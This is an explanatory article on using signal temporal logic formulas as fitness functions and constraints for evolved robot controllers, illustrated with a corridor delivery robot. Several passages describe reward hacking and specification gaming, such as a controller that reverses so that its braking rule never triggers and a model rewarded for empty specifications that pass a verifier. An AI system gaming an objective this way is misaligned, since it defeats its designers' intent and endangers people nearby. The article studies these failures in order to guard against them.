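# Temporal-logic specifications as fitness and constraints for evolved controllers

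## Evolved controllers, recorded runs and temporal logic

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. In a mobile robot, it is the program or neural network that reads the sensors and sets the motors. Engineers can write a controller by hand or use an evolutionary algorithm to search for one. The algorithm generates many candidates, tries each in simulation, keeps those that score well and varies them to make the next batch. The score is called fitness. When the machine will share its surroundings with people, fitness has to reflect safety as well as performance, and someone has to define "safe" in terms a computer can evaluate.

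Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events, such as "the robot always stays at least half a metre away from people" or "the robot reaches its goal within 20 seconds". Signal temporal logic (STL) is designed for measured physical quantities. A computer can check whether a recorded run satisfies an STL formula and can compute the robustness, a number that measures how strongly the run satisfies or violates the formula. An evolutionary algorithm can use robustness as fitness, or treat the formula as a constraint that every acceptable candidate must meet.

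However, a formula covers only what its author put into it, and evolutionary search often finds behaviour that its designers did not expect. An assessment of this method should therefore consider both how reliably it produces controllers that satisfy the formula and how much the formula protects against harms its author did not foresee.

### The evolutionary loop

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) describes a cycle that most work in the field shares. It starts with a population of often random, mostly useless controllers. Each one drives a real or simulated robot for a trial period, and a fitness function gives the trial a numerical score. Selection keeps the controllers with the best scores, mutation makes random changes to copies of them, and crossover combines parts of two of them. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats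 until a controller does the job well enough.

*Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Yu, 2021) illustrates the two kinds of variation, crossover and mutation, with strings of five binary digits. Crossover cuts the parents 01001 and 10100 after the second digit and swaps their tails, producing the children 01100 and 10001. Mutation might then flip the fourth digit of 01100, giving 01110. The algorithm scores the new strings, pools them with their parents, and keeps the best as the next population. In a controller, the digits could encode motor settings or the weights of a neural network.

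The algorithm does not need information about why one candidate scores better than another. Qian and Yu class evolutionary algorithms among the "derivative-free" methods, which use only each candidate's score, not how that score would change if the candidate changed slightly. Such methods work even when the score jumps abruptly, as it does when a robot that narrowly missed a wall now hits it. However, the search cannot distinguish between candidates with the same score. If one robot passes much closer to a child than another, the search can favor the safer one only if the score reflects the difference.

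Evolutionary methods differ in what they vary, and genetic programming varies the structure of the controller. Each candidate is an expression or a short program, such as "if the nearest person is closer than 1.5 m, drive at 0.2 m/s; otherwise drive at 0.8 m/s". Mutation can replace one branch with a new random branch, and crossover can insert a branch from another candidate. After many generations, the program may contain conditions that no designer supplied.

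Other methods fix the structure and tune only its numbers, such as the threshold and two speeds in the rule above or the thousands of weights in a neural network. An evolution strategy starts from one list of numbers, adds random noise to produce offspring, and shifts the list towards the offspring that scored best. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also adjusts the shape of the noise, so if candidates in which two parameters rose together have scored well, later samples will more often raise both. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, keeps roughly the best tenth, refits the distribution's mean and spread to those, and draws again.

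Nelson and colleagues found that about 40% of the work in evolutionary robotics up to 2008 used neural networks and about 30% used evolvable programs. Much of the work on legged robots tuned only the timing and joint positions of an existing walking program. An engineer may be able to understand a short evolved program by reading it, but generally not a list of network weights. The evidence about a network controller therefore consists of its runs, since, as Nelson and colleagues observe, direct testing is the only practical way to distinguish a well-trained network from a poorly trained one.

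### Why a fitness function is hard to write

People who set up an evolutionary search usually know what task they want the robot to do but not how it should do it. A good fitness function would express the task and leave the method open. Nelson and colleagues classified the fitness functions in use by how much prior knowledge of the solution each contained, and most contained a good deal.

A designer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles might reward it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something close. Evolution will then produce robots that turn when their front sensors fire, which is narrower than avoiding obstacles and, in some rooms, a different behavior. If the robot has to find a lamp, the designer might give partial credit for ending up near it. That is sensible guidance in an open room, but in a building with walls and corridors, the spot closest to the lamp may be a dead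 end on the wrong side of a wall.

One remedy is to score only the outcome, using what Nelson and colleagues call an "aggregate" fitness function. In their example, a robot collects objects and brings them to a nest, and its fitness is the number of objects in the nest at the end of the trial. The initial random controllers almost never bring back an object, so they all score zero, selection has no differences in fitness to act on, and the population does not improve. This is the bootstrap problem. Designers have mostly responded by rewarding promising behaviour as well as outcomes, and adjusting the mixture by trial and error. It is hard to say how often this fails because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, most attempts that produced no working controller have probably gone unpublished.

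Safety is even harder to score, because many natural scores are sums or averages over the whole run. If caution is measured by average distance to the nearest person, a robot that keeps 5 m away for 19 seconds and then presses against someone for one second scores about 4.75 m. A robot that keeps a steady 2 m scores only 2 m, so the collision ranks above the safe run. A penalty for every moment of contact would help, but the designer then has to choose its weight, which sets how many metres of progress towards the goal cancel one tenth of a second of contact. With any finite weight, the search may find a controller that gains more from progress than it loses through contact.

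Reward functions in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards it collects during its runs, have the same weakness. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking, in which a system earns reward by means its designers did not intend, among the reasons such functions have not made learned controllers trustworthy. Another is that rewards are a clumsy way to describe tasks that have several parts or stretch over time. For example, "Do not enter the conference room while a meeting is on, visit both offices again and again, and call at the break room at least once" is easy to express in temporal logic but awkward to express as a sum of rewards.

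A requirement on recorded runs avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns what the machine did. The recording shows, for example, whether the robot came within half a metre of a person. The requirement applies in the same way to an evolved expression, a neural network or a hand-written program, and it needs no theory of what the controller is "trying" to do. This matters particularly for evolved systems, because the search has no intentions and the resulting controller may have no component that corresponds to a goal, so explaining either in terms of motives would be guesswork.

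A plain true-or-false requirement does not avoid the bootstrap problem. If every controller in the first generation violates the requirement, they all get the same result, and selection has no basis for preferring one over another. This is the practical reason for the interest in robustness, which distinguishes a near miss from a gross violation.

### A delivery robot and its traces

A delivery robot in a corridor can serve as a running example. It starts at one end, has to carry a parcel to a goal near the other end, and may meet people on the way. Each run lasts 20 seconds. Three signals, that is, measured quantities that change over time, describe it:

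- d, the distance to the nearest person, in metres
- g, the distance to the goal, in metres
- v, the robot's speed, in metres per second

A trace is the record of all the signals over one run. If the simulator records the three values ten times a second, the trace of a 20-second run is a table with 201 rows. The figures below are every fortieth row of an invented run, in which one person stands in a doorway five metres along the corridor and the robot slows to pass.

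| Time (s) | d (m) | g (m) | v (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

A predicate is a condition on the signals at a single moment, such as d ≥ 0.5. In the general form that Manganaris and colleagues give, some function of the machine's state must be at least some threshold. The predicate d ≥ 0.5 is true in every row of the table. The predicate g ≤ 0.5, a reasonable reading of "the robot has arrived", is false in the first five rows and true in the last. Predicates turn columns of measurements into columns of true and false values, and temporal logic combines the values from different moments.

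The same controller produces a different trace if the person steps out of the doorway or a second person comes round the corner. A scenario is one starting state and one sequence of such disturbances. If a formula holds for one trace, the controller has satisfied it in one scenario.

### From programs to physical signals

The philosopher Arthur Prior began developing temporal logic in the 1950s, formalising tenses with questions of free will and foreknowledge in mind, and Hans Kamp studied the connectives "until" and "since" in 1968. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced temporal logic to computing. Earlier methods for proving programs correct dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. Amir Pnueli was interested in operating systems and other programs that are meant to keep running, for which, as he put it, "halting is rather an abnormal situation". Such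 programs have no final output to compare with the right answer, so their correctness has to be defined by how they behave as they run.

Pnueli modelled a system as a set of states with a rule for which state may follow which, and an execution as a sequence of states. He noted that the model covers programs that drive robots as well as programs that process data, provided that time advances in discrete steps. He used two operators to describe these sequences. G p means that p holds now and at every later state, and F p means that p holds now or at some later state. Together they express the standard requirement on an operating system, G (request → F grant), which means that whenever a request arrives, the system will eventually grant it. Vardi recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* that the operators "next" and "until" were added later, resulting in linear temporal logic,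 or LTL. "Linear" means that an execution is treated as a single line of states, without branches for other possible futures.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a system that grants each request after a hundred years satisfies the formula. Pnueli recognized this, but he treated whether a response comes within microseconds, milliseconds or seconds as a separate domain of questions. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, adds timing by attaching time intervals to the operators, so F[0,10] grant requires the grant within 10 time units. A restricted version, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), excludes intervals that consist of a single instant, so it has no operator for "exactly 5 seconds later".

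These logics still worked on true-or-false propositions, whereas a robot's sensors produce numbers. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, therefore took a part of MITL in which all intervals are bounded and added a fixed mapping from continuous values to propositions, which corresponds to the predicates in the table above. They could automatically turn a formula in the new logic into a monitor, a program that checks whether a signal of finite length satisfies the formula. They tried a prototype on traces from Matlab/Simulink, a widely used simulation package. Their logic was the beginning of STL, which Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe as LTL with two independent extensions, continuous time and numerical predicates. They think this simplicity partly explains STL's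 popularity, and add that other logics could in principle serve the same purpose.

The shift from programs to signals also moved the use of formulas from proof towards monitoring. For a small digital circuit, one can prove that every execution satisfies an LTL formula. For a machine that moves through the physical world, Bartocci and colleagues consider complete verification impossible, "if not meaningless", because no exact model of its surroundings exists. The usual practice is to simulate many scenarios and monitor each trace. Maler and Ničković's later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, explains that the monitor treats the system as a black box and detects faults in the behaviours it receives, but provides no guarantee about the rest.

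### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

STL formulas are built from predicates, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and three temporal operators. In the definitions below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and a and b are times in seconds, with a ≤ b.

- **Always:** G[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- **Eventually:** F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at one moment or more from t + a to t + b.
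- **Until:** φ U[a,b] ψ is true at time t if ψ is true at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true at every moment between t and t′.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. The robot's trace satisfies G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5) because its smallest distance to a person is 0.9 m. It also satisfies F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.5) because the robot is 0.3 m from the goal at the end. It violates F[0,15] (g ≤ 0.5) because the robot does not get within 0.5 m of the goal in the first 15 seconds.

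"Until" is useful when a condition should lapse. Whoever takes the parcel must come close to the robot, which would violate G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5). In contrast, (d ≥ 0.5) U[0,20] (g ≤ 0.5) requires the robot to keep its distance only until it arrives, and also requires it to arrive. "Until" and "not" are enough to define the other two operators, since F φ means "true until φ" and G φ means "not eventually not φ". Definitions of φ U ψ differ in details such as whether φ must still hold when ψ becomes true. With ten measurements a second, this can matter for a single row of the trace.

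The intervals count from the moment at which the formula is evaluated, and this makes it possible to nest operators. In the robot's trace F[0,4] (g ≤ 0.5) is false at second 0 and true at second 16. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit design: a signal x must always stay between −6 and 6, and whenever a trigger switches on, x must come between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and then remain there for at least 300. As a formula this is

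G ( |x| < 6 ∧ ( trigger switches on → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1) ) )

where ∧ means "and". The part F[0,600] G[0,300] reads "at some moment in the next 600 units there begins a stretch of 300 units throughout which".

A recording may end before the time window in a formula does. Suppose the formula is F[0,30] (g ≤ 0.5) and the trace stops after 20 seconds with the robot still under way. Bartocci and colleagues treat "eventually" as false if the event has not happened by the end of the trace, and "always" as true if nothing has violated it by then. Other authors allow a third verdict, "inconclusive". Under the first convention, a simulation that breaks off after three seconds passes every "always" requirement that the robot had not yet violated, so an evolutionary experiment should either run every candidate for the full time or count an early stop as a failure. The problem does not arise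 for the delivery robot as long as every run lasts 20 seconds and no formula covers later times.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements into two classes, following a distinction that Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and a liveness property demands some "good thing". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by asking what the beginning of an execution can settle:

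- A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right. Once the robot has come within half a metre of a person, nothing it does later will make "always at least half a metre" true of that run.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. However long the robot has dawdled, it may yet reach the goal, so "the robot eventually arrives", with no time limit, is never beyond rescue.

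Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Until", for example, requires one condition to hold without a break before a second is met, and also requires that the second eventually be met. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

Under their definition, a requirement that something good happen by a deadline is a safety property. If the robot has not arrived by second 20, F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.5) becomes permanently false at that moment. The same holds for any STL formula whose intervals are all bounded. This helps when working with recordings, because no finite trace can refute a true liveness property. If a designer writes "eventually" without a deadline and applies the convention of Bartocci and colleagues, the length of the simulation becomes the deadline, even if no one chose it for that purpose.

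In robotics, "safety requirement" usually means, more plainly, a condition that rules out harm rather than one that requires progress on the task. This plainer distinction is the useful one for evolutionary search. If the only requirement is a speed limit, G[0,20] (v ≤ 1), a robot that never leaves its starting point satisfies it perfectly, and random search easily finds such controllers. If the only requirement is F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.5), a robot that pushes through a group of people and arrives after 12 seconds satisfies it just as well as one that waits for them to pass.

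## Turning a safety requirement into a formula

Suppose the manager of an office building wants the delivery robot to "keep clear of people and reach the goal". One translation into STL is

G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.3)

The robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the nearest person for the whole 20-second run and come within 0.3 m of the goal at some point during it. The run tabulated above only just satisfies this formula, since it ends exactly 0.3 m from the goal.

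The formula contains six numbers, none of which came from the manager's sentence. Manganaris and colleagues remark that behaving "as desired" is ambiguous until someone models the system formally. Whoever wrote this formula had to settle several questions that the sentence left open, and different answers would have changed which controllers satisfy the formula.

### What the sentence leaves open

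"Keep clear" suggests a distance, but the designer must decide which points to measure between. If the simulator measures d from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person, and each has a radius of about 0.25 m, then d = 0.5 means that they are touching. If d is measured between their surfaces, the same value means a gap of half a metre. The designer must also choose between the person's true position, available in a simulator, and the position the robot's sensors report. If d comes from the sensors, a person they miss has no effect on it. Distance may also not be the right quantity. A robot that is 0.6 m from someone and closing at 1 m/s is more dangerous than one standing still at 0.4 m, yet only the second violates d ≥ 0.5.

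Specialists make mistakes at this step too. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a large test set of written requirements paired with STL formulas, and found errors in their own reference answers. One requirement was that the tip of a robot arm stay within 5 cm of a target. The reference formula instead confined it to a square that extended only half a centimetre to each side.

A clearance threshold of 1 m would fail the run in the table and stop any robot from getting past a person in a narrow corridor, but a much smaller one would allow runs that frighten people. The designer might take the number from a safety standard, from trials with volunteers, or from recorded runs that people have judged acceptable. The threshold for the goal depends on the job. Half a metre may count as arrival if a person collects the parcel, but 0.3 m is more realistic if the robot has to slide it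 onto a shelf.

The 20-second time window is the length of the simulation. The formula requires nothing after that, so a controller can satisfy it and still be driving at full speed towards a person 0.6 m away when the run ends. A longer simulation only postpones the problem, and a shorter window for the goal would favour robots that hurry past people.

"Reach" has two common meanings, which Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) distinguish in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Reachability means that a condition must hold at least once, and stabilization means that it must come to hold and then continue to hold. The formula above requires only reachability. A robot that drives straight over the goal at 1 m/s satisfies it, because the robot is within 0.3 m of the goal for 0.6 seconds. To make the robot stay there, the designer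 could write F[0,15] G[0,5] (g ≤ 0.3), which requires the robot to remain within 0.3 m of the goal for five seconds, starting no later than second 15 so that the five seconds fit into the recording.

The choices matter even for a single, fairly well-behaved run:

| Reading | Formula | Run in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Stay 0.5 m from people | G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5) | satisfied |
| Stay 1 m from people | G[0,20] (d ≥ 1) | violated |
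| Touch the goal within 20 s | F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.3) | satisfied |
| Touch the goal within 15 s | F[0,15] (g ≤ 0.3) | violated |
| Reach the goal and stay 5 s | F[0,15] G[0,5] (g ≤ 0.3) | violated |

"Keep clear" could also refer to either an outcome or the robot's conduct. Under G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5), a stationary robot fails if someone walks up to it. A search that includes such scenarios will favour robots that move away from people. The designer could require clearance only while the robot is moving, with G[0,20] (v > 0.1 → d ≥ 0.5). A stationary robot satisfies that formula, but so does one that creeps into somebody at 0.1 m/s.

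The small words between the parts of a sentence can be ambiguous as well. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". Writing A, B and C for "the robot is in that region", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", they give two translations:

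- F[0,10] B ∨ ( F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A )
- F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

Under the upper formula, the robot has to avoid A only if it is relying on C, so it may drive through A on its way to B. The lower formula forbids A altogether. If people are working in A, a planner that follows the upper formula may send the robot through them and still meet its specification.

Finally, the parts of a formula can conflict. If a person stands on the goal for the whole run, any robot within 0.3 m of the goal is also within 0.3 m of the person, so no controller can satisfy both halves of the formula. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents an automatic test of whether any signals could satisfy a set of requirements, and calls efficient consistency checking an important open problem. The robot's formula would pass such a test, since many signals satisfy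 it. The conflict comes from where the person stands in this scenario, and the designer would have to find it by simulation or by considering whether someone might be standing at the goal.

### Satisfying a rule by never triggering it

Many safety rules have the form "if this happens, do that". For the delivery robot, a natural one is to slow down within two seconds whenever a person is ahead:

G[0,18] ( person ahead → F[0,2] (v ≤ 0.2) )

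The outer window ends at second 18 so that the two seconds for braking always fit into the recording. Suppose "person ahead" is true when a forward-facing camera detects someone. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the implication is true whenever the camera detects no one, whatever the robot's speed.

A robot that reverses down the corridor at full speed satisfies this rule. Its camera faces the empty stretch it has just left, so "person ahead" is never true, and the rule still holds when the robot backs into someone. This is trivial satisfaction, also called vacuity, in which a run satisfies the formula without achieving what the formula was meant to ensure.

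An evolutionary search can easily produce such a controller. The reversing robot and the robot that brakes properly get the same result from the formula, so selection doesn't favor the one that brakes. Braking is also harder to evolve, because the camera signal has to influence the motors in the right direction and at the right time, whereas reversing may only require flipping the sign of one parameter. If fitness also rewards fast delivery, the reversing robot scores higher because it never brakes.

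A robot can also exploit the rule without satisfying it vacuously. While a person is ahead, the rule requires only that the robot be slow at some moment in each two-second window. A robot that drives straight at someone and brakes for an instant every two seconds meets this requirement. This is specification gaming, in which behaviour satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. A check for vacuity would miss it because the "if" part is true throughout.

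### Vacuity checks

Researchers who verify computer systems call this problem antecedent failure, after the antecedent, or "if" part, of a rule. Dokhanchi and colleagues illustrate it with the rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. If a modelling error prevents any request from occurring, the system satisfies the rule, but the engineers learn nothing about acknowledgements. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a more general definition, under which a formula is vacuous for a system if it has a part that one could replace with any other formula without changing whether the system satisfies the whole. For the reversing robot, one could replace "v ≤ 0.2" with "v ≥ 100" and the rule would still hold.

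Dokhanchi and colleagues developed checks for two stages of the work. The checks for the earlier stage need only the formula. They look for formulas that no signal can satisfy, formulas that every signal satisfies, and parts that make no difference. One example came from a survey in which they asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise English requirements. The requirement was that, at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed should exceed 100 and remain above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

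F[0,30] ( v > 100 → G[0,20] (v > 100) )

Every possible run satisfies this formula, including one in which the car stays parked. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, which makes the implication true, and "eventually" requires only one such moment. Otherwise, the speed stays above 100 for the full 30 seconds, so the implication is true at the start. Replacing the arrow with "and" fixes the formula.

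A check of this kind must account for how predicates depend on each other. A speed above 100 is also above 80, and a tool that treated the two predicates as unrelated would miss errors that result from this overlap. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split a signal's range into non-overlapping pieces before analysing the formula. The analysis is computationally hard in general, but manageable in practice because people write short formulas.

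Inspecting the formula would not expose the reversing robot, because the braking rule is sensible and some runs satisfy it in the intended way. The tool's later stage helps here by examining recorded runs and reporting those that satisfy a formula vacuously. In an evolutionary experiment, the monitor could record whether "person ahead" was ever true in each scenario, and the designer could decline to count runs where it was never true as evidence that the robot brakes.

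Someone still has to interpret the report. Suppose the designer replaces the camera with the true distance to the nearest person in any direction, and writes G[0,18] (d ≤ 1.5 → F[0,2] (v ≤ 0.2)). A robot can still satisfy this rule without ever triggering it, but only by staying more than 1.5 m away from everyone, which is hardly a fault. The new rule is better because its "if" part depends on something the robot cannot change by turning its camera away. Dokhanchi and colleagues say that their checks find some logical errors but not all. A rule that is free of vacuity can still be the wrong rule, for instance because it leaves out a harm.

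### Penalising empty specifications

Empty specifications are also a problem when a search varies the specification for a fixed program. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write specifications for existing programs. The programs were in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the specifications described inputs and outputs, without temporal operators. In Dafny, a "requires" clause states which inputs the specification covers, and an "ensures" clause states what must be true of the output. The verifier therefore accepts any program with "ensures true", which places no condition on the output, or with "requires false", which covers no input.

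Huang and colleagues gave a model 0.05 for producing readable code, 0.15 more if the code compiled, 0.30 more if the verifier accepted it, and up to another 0.50 for how much the specification ruled out. Under these rules alone, training would favour an empty specification, which would receive 0.50, over a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification, which would receive 0.20. They therefore gave zero reward to any specification that contained an empty clause. They did not report a training run without this penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

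The penalty deals only with blatant cases, and the last 0.50 was meant for the rest. Huang and colleagues ran each program on sample inputs, changed the outputs to wrong ones, and rewarded a specification according to the share of wrong outputs it rejected. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives 5, and the wrong outputs included 3, 14 and 100. A specification that requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects all three.

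In another of their examples, which closely resembles the braking rule, a program searches a list for a name. The dataset's specification required only that the name be in the list whenever the program answers "found", so a program that always answers "not found" would satisfy it. This specification rejected two of eight wrong results. A specification from the trained model, which also required the answer "found" whenever the name is present, rejected all eight.

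The overall gains were moderate. On a test set of longer programs, the largest model's specifications rejected 24% of wrong results on average, up from 18% before reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model without the reward for passing the verifier. Its specifications rejected more wrong results than those of the full method, but fewer of them passed the verifier than before training. Rewarding strictness alone pushes a model towards specifications that are too strict.

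The method would carry over to robots fairly directly. Before starting a search, a designer could collect a few traces that the formula should reject, such as a robot reversing into someone, braking for an instant every two seconds, or passing over the goal at full speed. If the formula accepts any of them, it needs revision. The collection would include only failures someone had thought of, but it would take just an afternoon to make, and the designer could add to it whenever the search produced a new failure.

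### How well people write and read temporal logic

All of this assumes that the people involved understand the formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began to doubt this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning with LTL, the older logic without numerical signals or time limits. The speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

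They ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, which gave the researchers material for the later rounds. Those rounds involved 57 students from the following year, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Writing formulas went considerably worse than reading them:

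| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Without the outer G, the braking rule becomes "person ahead → F[0,2] (v ≤ 0.2)", which applies only at time 0. The delivery robot starts from rest, so its speed is below 0.2 m/s at that moment and every run satisfies the formula, even if the robot later fails to slow down for a person.

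About half of the 57 students misread "until", taking "x until y" to allow runs in which y never happens. Someone who reads (d ≥ 0.5) U[0,20] (g ≤ 0.3) this way will think that the robot need not arrive. Others believed that x must stop being true when y begins. People also added or dropped "eventually". Some apparent errors were reasonable readings of unclear English. When a question said that a blue light "will turn on", some students required the light to be off first, but the researchers had meant only that it would be on now or later.

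Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, studied a task closer to approving a robot's specification. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups, and showed each of them 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red robots. Each case gave a starting position and an STL formula that constrained the blue team's plans. Participants judged whether the formula guaranteed a win, could not be satisfied by any plan, or allowed plans in which blue loses. They earned extra money for correct answers.

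Accuracy was 45% ± 20% (mean and standard deviation). Half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "guarantees a win" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer, giving it more often than not even when the formula allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a formula is safe only if every plan that satisfies it is safe. In a safety review, this is the worse kind of error, because the reviewer's job is to notice formulas that permit harm.

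Each formula appeared as raw symbols, indented English text, or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but format did not significantly affect accuracy, and neither did the formula's complexity or the participant's age. Education level and familiarity with formal methods did affect accuracy significantly, though familiarity correlated only weakly with score (0.28). Participants familiar with formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

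Siu and colleagues also reviewed the support for the common claim that formal specifications are easy for humans to interpret. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

The study used a single game that was new to everyone, and only 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods, so it is weak evidence about engineers who check formulas for a machine they know well. The formulas were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols, so the lack of an effect of complexity may not extend to the long specifications of real systems. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether active learning, in which people work through the material themselves, would help. Accuracy was higher, at 65% ± 15%, but active learning does not explain the rise, because participants who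 had it, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who did not.

### Translation by language models

If people find the formulas hard to write, a language model might write them instead. The most direct recent evidence for STL comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained a small model, ReasonSTL, to reason step by step and call simple tools for unit conversion and arithmetic. They compared it with much larger general-purpose models on about 200 requirements that people had written in English and Chinese. ReasonSTL produced the correct formula 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 53% and DeepSeek-V4 51%.

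Part of this could be an artefact of scoring, because the computer compared each answer with a single reference formula and could reject a correct answer written in a different form. On the main English test set, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.7's formulas matched the reference, but human judges who accepted any formula that preserved the meaning marked 53% correct in a sample of 100. They marked 53% correct for ReasonSTL and 50% for DeepSeek-V4, so about half of the translations were wrong even by the more lenient criterion.

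Results are better on easier sentences. On an older benchmark, whose English sentences come from a fixed grammar, a version of ReasonSTL reached 81% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 66%. A system that combines a specially trained model with retrieved examples, described in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), reached 45%. Ye and colleagues tested models available in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

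ReasonSTL made a mistake that Greenman's students also often made. One requirement was that an antenna's pitch stay under 1.2 degrees during a two-minute manoeuvre and, whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees, fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. ReasonSTL put the second condition outside the "always", so it applied only at the start. Among 75 wrong answers from GPT-5.4, 40% contained an invented temporal operator, typically because the model treated a phrase such as "surges past 75 amperes" as a requirement about the moment of crossing, when it meant "is above 75". About a third contained errors in numbers or units.

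Ambiguous sentences are a separate difficulty because a translator that returns one formula has to pick one reading. Fushimi and colleagues built a system that returns every reading that a sentence's grammar supports, with a plausibility score for each. On five ambiguous instructions with 14 readings in total, it recovered all 14, while ChatGPT recovered 11. But the scores are a poor guide to safety. For an instruction to reach B and then reach C "while avoiding A", the system gave 99% to the reading in which the robot has to avoid A only after reaching B. The system also needs the sentence to state its time limits, so it could not translate "keep clear of people and reach the goal" without further assumptions.

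Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replaced text generation with a series of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must never enter a certain place. They assembled the LTL formula from the answers, so every formula is grammatical. On one of their three benchmarks, the method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best language model they had trained for the task. As they point out, a grammatical formula can still differ in meaning from the one the user intended.

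So far, these translators save effort, but a person must still check the formula, and Siu's participants did badly at checking. A translator that is wrong half the time is poorly suited to reviewers who tend to approve the formula they are shown. Ye and colleagues regard their system as a drafting assistant whose output needs expert review. Better models may well lower the error rate, but no translator can recover a threshold that the requirement never stated. Most requirements in these tests included their numbers, but the building manager's did not, so a model that fills in "0.5 m" is making a safety decision for the manager.

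It may be more promising to have people judge behaviour instead of formulas. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing users the path that a robot would take under each reading. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a specification, and asking people which of several specifications is right instead of whether a given one is. Neither group has tested its proposal on users. For the delivery robot, the manager could watch a simulation of the robot backing down the corridor into someone, then say whether "slow down when a person is ahead" was supposed to allow that.

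## Measuring how strongly a run satisfies a formula

Robustness is a number that replaces the true-or-false result for a run. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler published the usual definition in 2010. It starts with the predicates and works outwards through the formula, much as a monitor does when checking whether the formula is true.

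### From margins to a score

Each predicate supplies a margin, the amount by which it holds or fails at one moment. The predicate d ≥ 0.5 has the margin d − 0.5, and g ≤ 0.3 has the margin 0.3 − g. The remaining rules combine these margins. In the form that Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, and many others use, they are:

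- **Not:** change the sign.
- **And:** take the smaller of the two scores.
- **Or:** take the larger.
- **Always, G[a,b] φ:** take the smallest score that φ has at any moment from t + a to t + b.
- **Eventually, F[a,b] φ:** take the largest.
- **Until, φ U[a,b] ψ:** for each moment t′ from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of two numbers: the score of ψ at t′, and the lowest score of φ from t up to, but not including, t′. The result is the largest value that any t′ yields.

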